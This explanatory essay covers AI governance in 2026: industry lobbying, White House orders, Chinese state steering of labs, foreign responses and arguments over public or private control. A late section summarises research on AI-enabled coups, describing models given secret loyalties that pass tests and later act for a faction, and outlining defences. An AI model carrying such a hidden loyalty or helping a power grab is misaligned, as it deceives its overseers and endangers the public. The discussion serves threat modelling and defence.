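| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns | As for Andreessen and Horowitz |

The rows overlap because some of the donors' money paid for the groups' campaigns. Not all of the donations were about AI, since Musk and Andreessen have many other political interests.

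The two groups' success rates are a poor measure of their influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge calculates that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

The fiercest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, and his defeat may have frightened other legislators. OpenAI employees also objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

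### What the influence achieved

The best evidence of influence is about telephone calls to the president. In May 2026 Trump shelved the first draft of his order on voluntary testing hours before he was due to sign it. Unnamed sources told Semafor that Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop it. The Decoder, drawing on the Washington Post and Politico, says they warned that the testing could slow AI development. Musk said he had spoken to Trump only after the decision and had not known what was in the order.

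According to one source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the shorter testing period in the June order and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. If the sources are right, a few men with personal access changed a national policy within days. But they did not speak for every lab, since OpenAI had supported the May draft. Trump also disliked that draft, so they may have been urging him to do what he already wanted.

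Federal officials have also helped the industry against the states. In February the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The report does not connect the letter to a request from a lab. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary, with 69.5% of the vote.

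The industry has done worse in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House's FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing certain duties on developers, but one of its sponsors now plans to let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Even candidates who accepted donors' help did not always support their policies. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Donors may still have bought access to legislators, which is useful for blocking a bill because it can fail in either house. Outsiders rarely see such influence, so the public record probably understates it.

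### How a merger differs from rivalry and partnership

In a partnership, a lab and a government cooperate because both gain, but either can refuse the other and survive. They become rivals when each tries to make the final decision on the same question. In a merger, the same people decide for both, or each side has such a large stake in the other's success that refusing makes little sense. A merger removes the check that each side placed on the other, and could let them seize power together. It can look like a very good partnership because the two sides rarely quarrel in public.

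One test of whether a lab has merged with the state is whether the government still enforces the law against it. The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas in October 2026, within weeks of their signing the White House Accord, which suggests that they had not merged with it. Another test is who chooses a company's leaders. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, while its board was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. Nvidia makes chips, not frontier models, and its board could have refused. But if presidents regularly influenced such appointments, boards would start choosing people the president liked.

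Public shareholdings, such as the 5% stake in OpenAI under discussion, could also move governments and labs towards a merger. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) would limit the conflict of interest by putting any shares in a separate public fund with few or no voting rights, and would give the company no exemption from liability or antitrust law. These rules would keep ownership passive only as long as later governments kept them.

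### How China directs its labs

China can direct an AI lab without taking it over. The Cairo Review calls its method "state steering". Officials can use data rules, compulsory registration of models, cybersecurity reviews, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power, and the Communist Party has its own channels into companies. A lab remains private but has many reasons to do what officials want.

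Another tool is the golden share, which Washington also used with U.S. Steel. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. In 2023 an investor linked to the internet regulator took 1% of one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries. Both businesses publish content. The stakes are a precedent for directing an AI lab, but are not evidence that officials direct Alibaba's model developers this way.

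Chinese officials can also restrict travel by people who work in AI and the sale of AI companies. News organisations reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had collected some employees' passports, and that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Later that year, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. China reviewed the deal, reportedly kept two founders from leaving the country, and blocked the deal in 2026. The move to Singapore therefore gave Manus's owners less protection than they had probably hoped for.

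Such powers can also be used against a much larger company, as China did with Ant Group. In 2020 regulators stopped Ant's flotation, which would have raised more than $34 billion. The following spring they fined its affiliate Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. Without nationalising Ant, the state made it reorganise under closer financial supervision, and in January 2023 Jack Ma gave up control.

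These measures may also lead entrepreneurs who expect the same treatment to invest less or leave. In 2025 China passed a law to reassure private businesses. The Cairo Review argues that officials know a blunt takeover could drive away the researchers who make a lab valuable. It predicts formal nationalisation only if milder methods fail, for instance if an indispensable lab resisted guidance or a military crisis over Taiwan cut off its chips.

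### Whether a Chinese lab could be a rival centre of power

DeepSeek, founded in 2023, became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower reported cost. Singh and Reuel use DeepSeek as their example of a company strengthening a state. Its models block discussion of the Tiananmen Square protests, as Chinese rules require, and the models now run in hundreds of products and government services. Singh and Reuel also cite reports that the authorities use DeepSeek's technology for mass surveillance and are exploring military uses.

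The Cairo Review, by contrast, finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved with the country's arms industry. Both accounts could be right, because anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's models, and a military unit can run them without asking or telling the company. Reports that an army uses DeepSeek's models are therefore weaker evidence of cooperation than similar reports about a lab that keeps its weights private.

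Open weights also make it harder for a company to rival the state. DeepSeek cannot block a particular use once someone has its model files, whereas Anthropic could when it negotiated with the Pentagon. Alibaba has also released the weights of many of its models, although it is a much larger company with its own cloud business.

No Chinese lab is known to have stuck to a decision of public consequence that the government openly opposed. By that standard, none is a rival centre of power within China. Labs may well win some private disagreements, since officials depend on their expertise, but these would leave little trace. Outside China, however, a government that builds its services on DeepSeek's models depends on the company's next release, whether or not Beijing has a say in it.

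### Britain and the European Union

For a government without a leading lab, a dispute between Washington and a lab is between two outside powers. When the June order took Anthropic's two models offline, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, said the interruption affected customers in Britain as well as the United States. He raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, as the Estonian technology site am.ee (2026) relays.

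The investment is too small to give Britain an equivalent of Fable 5, since a single machine like Colossus cost several times as much. The money could keep some research and public services running on other models. Google DeepMind, a leading lab, has its headquarters in London. British courts have jurisdiction over its offices and staff there, but Google bought the company in 2014, and its American parent has the final say over releases. Britain gained broad powers to block such takeovers on security grounds only in 2022.

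The European Union relies more on law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

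These powers address a different problem from the one European ministers had with Mythos. The Commission can keep an unsafe model out of Europe and require access to models covered by the law for its own evaluations. It cannot make a company sell a model to European banks, and its authority is weakest over models that developers have not put on the European market. If the US government forbids an export, a European order could leave the company unable to comply with both.

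Singh and Reuel expect the EU's rules to spread through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect, in which a company applies European standards everywhere because running separate versions is expensive. The American directive in June had a similar effect, because a rule about foreigners cut off everyone. Europe's influence depends on the size of its market and works more slowly.

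### Australia and India

Australia has opened an inquiry into OpenAI's breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australian law can apply to interference with computers in Australia, whoever is responsible. But much of the evidence about OpenAI's systems is likely to be in the United States, where Australian officials cannot search an office on their own authority. They may need cooperation from the company or help from the US government. Their most direct leverage is over OpenAI's business in Australia, but using it would also affect Australians who rely on the company's products.

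India is trying to reduce its dependence by giving domestic developers public funding and access to computing power through its IndiaAI Mission. Kalash mentions reports that the government could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. He thinks the principle matters more than the size of the stake, because a state that pays for the computing power can claim part of the value it creates.

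Shares in Sarvam would give India some ownership of a domestic company but no say over Anthropic or OpenAI. A less capable model that India can run itself may be enough for translation or government services, and nobody in Washington could switch it off. But it would be a poor substitute for a model like Mythos for finding software flaws, and being a year behind in that work could leave a country's banks exposed.

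Downloading a Chinese model is a cheaper alternative. The Cairo Review expects the Fable episode to make these models more attractive outside the United States, because a government can keep running a downloaded copy whatever the US or Chinese government decides later. The government using the model would still have to check it for censorship and hidden weaknesses, and the developer might not publish the next version.

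## Who should hold the power

Deciding who ought to control AI takes reasons that the losing side could also accept. Governments without a leading lab mostly have to live with decisions made in Washington or San Francisco, but that does not show that the right people are making them. The prediction in Stratechery that a state will crush a lab that claims independence does not show who should have control either, because a state can win without deserving to.

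### A bomb with a switch

Torenberg imagines a private bomb-maker in 1945, McBombalds, that offers President Truman either a bomb that disarms itself near cities or a demonstration over an uninhabited area. The company keeps its own bombs and can switch off the safeguard on them. Its head, Oppenheimer, agrees that the government should eventually take charge of nuclear policy.

McBombalds claims the power to refuse to help destroy cities, to limit what a buyer can do after the sale, and to keep a nuclear arsenal. Torenberg treats these as one power, but someone could admire the refusal and still find the arsenal intolerable. A government could take the bombs without forcing the engineers to build more.

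Truman's claim to the bomb rests on voters being able to remove him, whereas nobody outside McBombalds could remove its board. But voters had little control over the real bomb in 1945, and elections let them judge the decision to use it only afterwards. Truman had been elected only as vice president and learned the details of the project after Roosevelt's death. Only a few members of Congress knew about it.

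Suppose instead that the president had cancelled elections and was ignoring the courts. Many people would be glad of the switch, but the company would have to decide when a government had become lawless, and it could be mistaken or dishonest. The American government of 2026 had not gone that far. When Judge Lin provisionally suspended the orders against Anthropic in March, the government appealed. As long as officials obey judges, a company can sue and does not need a switch.

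If five companies sold atomic bombs and one refused to supply Truman, he could buy from another and would have little reason to force the first to sell. The company's refusal would spare it responsibility for bombing a city but would not prevent the bombing. There would also be five private arsenals instead of one.

Finally, suppose the same product also ran hospitals. A company that could switch it off would have power over patients as well as generals, and so would a government that seized it. The case for keeping bombs out of private hands would be as strong as before, but it would no longer justify giving the government the whole product. AI most closely resembles this version, so arguments about weapons are less conclusive than Torenberg suggests.

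Four positions in the 2026 debate give different answers.

| Position | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Elected control | Voters can remove the leaders who command the armed forces. A supplier that forbids a lawful use makes part of a military decision. | Suppliers should follow the law and the elected government. |
| Property and the rule of law | Owners may set terms for a sale or refuse it. If officials can ruin them for that, every firm stays in business at the government's pleasure. | The state should act through general laws and the mildest remedy that works. |
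| Refusal | Technology can allow harmful uses before lawmakers respond. A maker is responsible for what it knowingly supplies. | A company may refuse such uses, and the state may buy elsewhere. |
| Public ownership | Decisions about AI can endanger everyone. Private owners answer to investors. | The public should own the labs. |

### Elected leaders and military decisions

Palmer Luckey wants decisions about military AI to stay "in the hands of the people". Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, reports him saying that anyone who wants a defence company to go beyond the law is asking for a "corporatocracy". Luckey holds this view regardless of who is in the White House. He says he would sell only to countries the US government allows.

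Obeying a ban on sales is a smaller duty than supplying one's own government for every lawful purpose, which democracies rarely require in peacetime. Luckey's example is Google, which left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Its withdrawal did not decide American foreign policy, and other contractors, including Palantir, carried on with the work.

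Luckey can answer that this worked only because other companies were willing. If every capable company had refused, their executives would have limited what an elected president could do. Emil Michael made a similar complaint about Anthropic on television, saying the Pentagon had found itself "dependent on this one provider" (quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, 2026). That dependence is a good reason for the Pentagon to find more suppliers, as it did when it signed agreements with OpenAI and xAI, but it is a reason to compel a company only if no other supplier exists.

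Luckey's argument also suits some decisions better than others. Elected leaders have a strong claim to decide which wars to fight, but a weaker one to decide, without outside limits, how closely to watch voters, because a government that can monitor its opponents may damage the elections that give it authority.

### Property and the rule of law

Dean Ball thinks the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic put all private property at risk. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, he imagines the military asking Google for everyone's search data and threatening to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it objects. He sees no difference in principle between that and what happened to Anthropic.

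Ball also shows that private limits on military technology are routine. A telecommunications contract may exclude certain countries, and a fighter jet's maker may certify it only for certain conditions. He distinguishes a warranty that lapses above a given altitude from a clause forbidding the air force to fly that high. The clause sets policy, and he disliked Anthropic's terms for doing the same. But no law forbids such clauses, and he doubts that anyone could draft a workable law separating technical limits from policy ones.

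Property rights are a poor defence for McBombalds, however. The law decides what people may own, and no democracy has to let a company own atomic bombs just because it built them first. If an AI model became that dangerous, legal ownership would be a weak reason to let the company keep it.

Ball's argument can accommodate this, because he objects to arbitrary punishment rather than to all government control. On The Frontier's podcast *Anthropic, State, and Utopia with Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan*, he and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, discuss an alternative to nationalisation and anarchy in which Congress would restrict dangerous models by a general law and pay compensation where it took property. But Ball considers "passing a law" increasingly a joke in American politics. If he is right, officials will keep using old powers for new purposes, and companies will keep using contracts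 to set rules that statutes could set.

He also warns against assuming that "democratic" control means control by the government. A government can lose touch with the people it represents, but so can a company, and customers do not elect its board. His warning is a stronger reason to limit whoever controls AI than to prefer the companies.

### Refusing what the law has not yet addressed

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for Anthropic's two exceptions. On surveillance, he wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine many into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do this for huge numbers of people. In his view this is legal only because the law has "not yet caught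 up".

His main objection to autonomous weapons was that current models are too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, and said the Pentagon had declined Anthropic's offer to work with it on making them more reliable. That objection should disappear as models and safeguards improve, whereas better technology makes the surveillance problem worse.

The phrase "not yet caught up" implies that lawmakers would forbid the practice if they considered it, but they may have considered it and decided not to. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop agencies from buying such data without a warrant, but the Senate never voted on it. Amodei can cite the House vote as evidence of public concern. His critics can reply that the bill did not become law, and that nobody elected Anthropic to impose the restriction itself.

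Amodei's best defence is that a refusal by Anthropic, unlike a law, covers only its own product. The statement accepts that the Pentagon may choose other contractors, and Congress could override the refusal. This defence weakens as the product becomes harder to replace. It also protects refusals that Amodei's supporters would dislike, such as a company declining to let a health ministry use its model for a vaccination campaign. Anyone who defends the right to refuse should accept it in both cases.

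Reason's article proposes building the limits into the technology itself. It compares ethical training for AI models with encryption, which activists built because they did not trust governments to keep their promises. But encryption users hold their own keys, whereas a lab chooses what its model will refuse, so this solution leaves a good deal of power with the lab.

### Public ownership

Schneier and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, favour public ownership if the labs fail financially. They would split each lab in two. A public body like a national laboratory would develop the models under the oversight of Congress. Local or regional bodies would own the computing centres and run them like water or electricity utilities, with regulated prices. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs, though none has replaced a leading private company.

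If the government waited for a lab to fail before taking it over, compensation would cost much less, because shares in a bankrupt lab are worth little. Keeping the staff would be harder. Schneier and Sanders would bring the highest salaries into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied researchers leave. Their national laboratory model does not require this, since contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories and can set pay more freely.

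Ackerman wants the state to use the Defense Production Act as its lever, without waiting for a collapse or paying the owners. He calls the matter a "sovereignty question". In an earlier Forever Wars essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he was more cautious, conceding that the Act might not allow outright nationalisation. He suggested using a future bailout to impose contract prices just short of confiscation. He also wanted to threaten to add judges to the Supreme Court to make it abandon its 1952 ruling on the steel mills.

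That plan would weaken one of the main checks on the government as owner. A president who can seize an industry without a clear law, and whom judges are afraid to stop, could use its AI against political opponents. Ackerman describes the companies' owners as a reactionary oligarchy, but the powers he wants to create would pass to whoever won the next election.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer makes a related free-market objection. He expects companies under state control to concentrate on pleasing politicians, and cites OECD reports of politically motivated interference in state-owned firms. Supporters of public ownership can reply that private labs also court politicians. Unlike Ackerman, Schneier and Sanders at least divide the public owner's power between Congress and local bodies.

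Another argument for public ownership, made in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that the industry built AI by taking humanity's collective work. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) answers that "influence does not create ownership", since all inventors build on earlier work. If the public does have a claim, it is more naturally a claim to payment. A writer whose books helped to train a model may deserve some of the profits, but that would not settle who should decide whether the army can use the model.

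Taking shares would also tie the public interest to company profits, as Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, interviewed in Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026), would rather fund open models that communities can adapt, so that the big labs "aren't the only players in town".

### Concentrated power as the danger

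All four positions are about which institution deserves control. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry more about how few people might hold it. Today, anyone who seizes a country needs many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep the state running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could remove that protection by doing their work.

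Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to that leader alone. Someone could build into a model a secret loyalty to a person or group, so that it passes ordinary tests and later acts on their behalf. A small group could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

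Heads of state are best placed to use openly loyal AI systems, because they can order the army and civil service to adopt them and dismiss people who might object. A lab's leaders have better opportunities to plant secret loyalties in a model, since they control its training. If the armed forces later adopted that model, those leaders could turn it against the government. They could also keep their best model for themselves. A model with a secret loyalty might help train its successors and pass the loyalty on.

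These scenarios require systems much more capable and more widely deployed than those of 2026, and nobody is known to have planted such a loyalty in a leading model. The argument is still useful because armies and ministries choose their suppliers years before they depend on them fully. It also applies to the clause at the centre of the Pentagon dispute, which permits all lawful uses. That clause restrains a commander only if someone in the chain of command will refuse an unlawful order, and when AI does the work, the model may have to do the refusing.

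Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to train models not to assist a coup and to write the same rule into their government contracts. Independent teams should test whether models follow the rule and check them for secret loyalties. Developers should also guard models against tampering and give several outside groups access to their most powerful capabilities. But the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" seems to cover a refusal trained into a military model, so the Pentagon might have a reason to exclude a supplier that trained its models this way.

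Governments would enforce most of these measures through purchasing terms, laws and executive orders, but they would also need rules for themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person control enough military systems to stage a coup. A president planning to stay in power illegally would be unlikely to enforce that limit, so they want technical experts in the legislature as well as the executive. Congress would still have to get classified information from the officials it was overseeing.

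### One Western project or several

Some proposals would put all the leading researchers and chips into one government-backed project. This would go further than licensing, under which several labs could still train leading models. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, ask whether a single project would be wise.

A single project would give spies fewer places to attack, and Western labs would stop racing one another. Its effect on China is harder to predict. If the project pulled far ahead, it could slow down and still stay ahead, but China might respond by speeding up its own work. Research might go faster with pooled resources, or slower because of bureaucracy and the loss of competition.

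Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a single project would be better or worse overall. They tentatively guess that it would be worse, because it would concentrate power. By definition, it would give one organisation the exclusive access that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about. Forethought published their analysis as a rough research note. Hadshar and Davidson also helped to write *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the agreement between the two works is not independent support.

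Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends partly on whether concentrated power or loss of control is the greater danger. Several competing labs can limit one another's power if people keep control of their AI systems. But if a careless lab is likely to lose control of a dangerous system, more labs mean more chances of disaster, and one cautious project might be safer. Hadshar and Davidson would work on making either arrangement less dangerous instead of pushing for a single project. A government that did choose a single project could still let outsiders inspect it and forbid its leaders to run its most capable systems alone.

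### Ways to divide control

Several arrangements would spread control more widely. They can work together, and none has to give one organisation all four kinds of control.

| Arrangement | Ownership | Direction of development | Access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Companies | Companies, with safety duties set by Congress | Companies, unless a regulator lawfully blocks a release | Limits set by Congress for companies and the military |
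| Courts | Owners, protected against unlawful seizure | Companies, which can challenge government orders | Company or regulator, subject to appeal | Users, within the law as judges interpret it |
| Outside auditors | Companies | Companies, with outsiders checking their tests | Companies or a regulator, informed by the findings | Users, with independent checks |
| Several labs | Several sets of owners | Each lab separately | Each lab, though customers can switch | Each lab and its customers, by contract |
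| International project | Member states and other investors | A joint board | Members, under agreed rules | Each member, within treaty limits |

A statute would help most with the dispute over surveillance, because it could forbid the practice whichever model an agency used, while Anthropic's contract could restrict only Claude. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve large government deployments of AI, much as the Senate approves treaties and senior appointments. A vote beforehand would make secret or hasty deployments harder, but it would offer less protection when the president's party controlled Congress and voted as the president wished.

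Courts can make officials follow such a law, but usually only after someone learns of a violation and sues. People under secret surveillance may never find out. Auditors could discover these hidden violations if they can see how agencies use AI as well as how companies train it. The auditors under the White House Accord report to the labs' own boards. To divide control, they would have to report to a regulator or a committee of Congress that could act on what they found.

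Keeping several labs in business lets customers switch, but it does little if all the owners want the same thing. Peter Dorman's 2026 Jacobin article *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* proposes purpose trusts, which would own companies and put stated public purposes ahead of profit. Different trusts could have different priorities. Outsiders would need a way to hold each trust's trustees to its purpose, since OpenAI and Anthropic also began with public missions. Open models would spread access much further, but no lab, court or ministry could take back a dangerous one after people had downloaded it.

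An international project could divide control among countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines joint development by governments, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft treaty. One model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Members' votes depended largely on their investment, and the American member began with about 61% of the votes. Similar terms might persuade Washington to join an AI project, while giving its partners a formal say they lacked over Mythos. But with 61% of the votes, the United States could still win any decision that needed only a simple majority.
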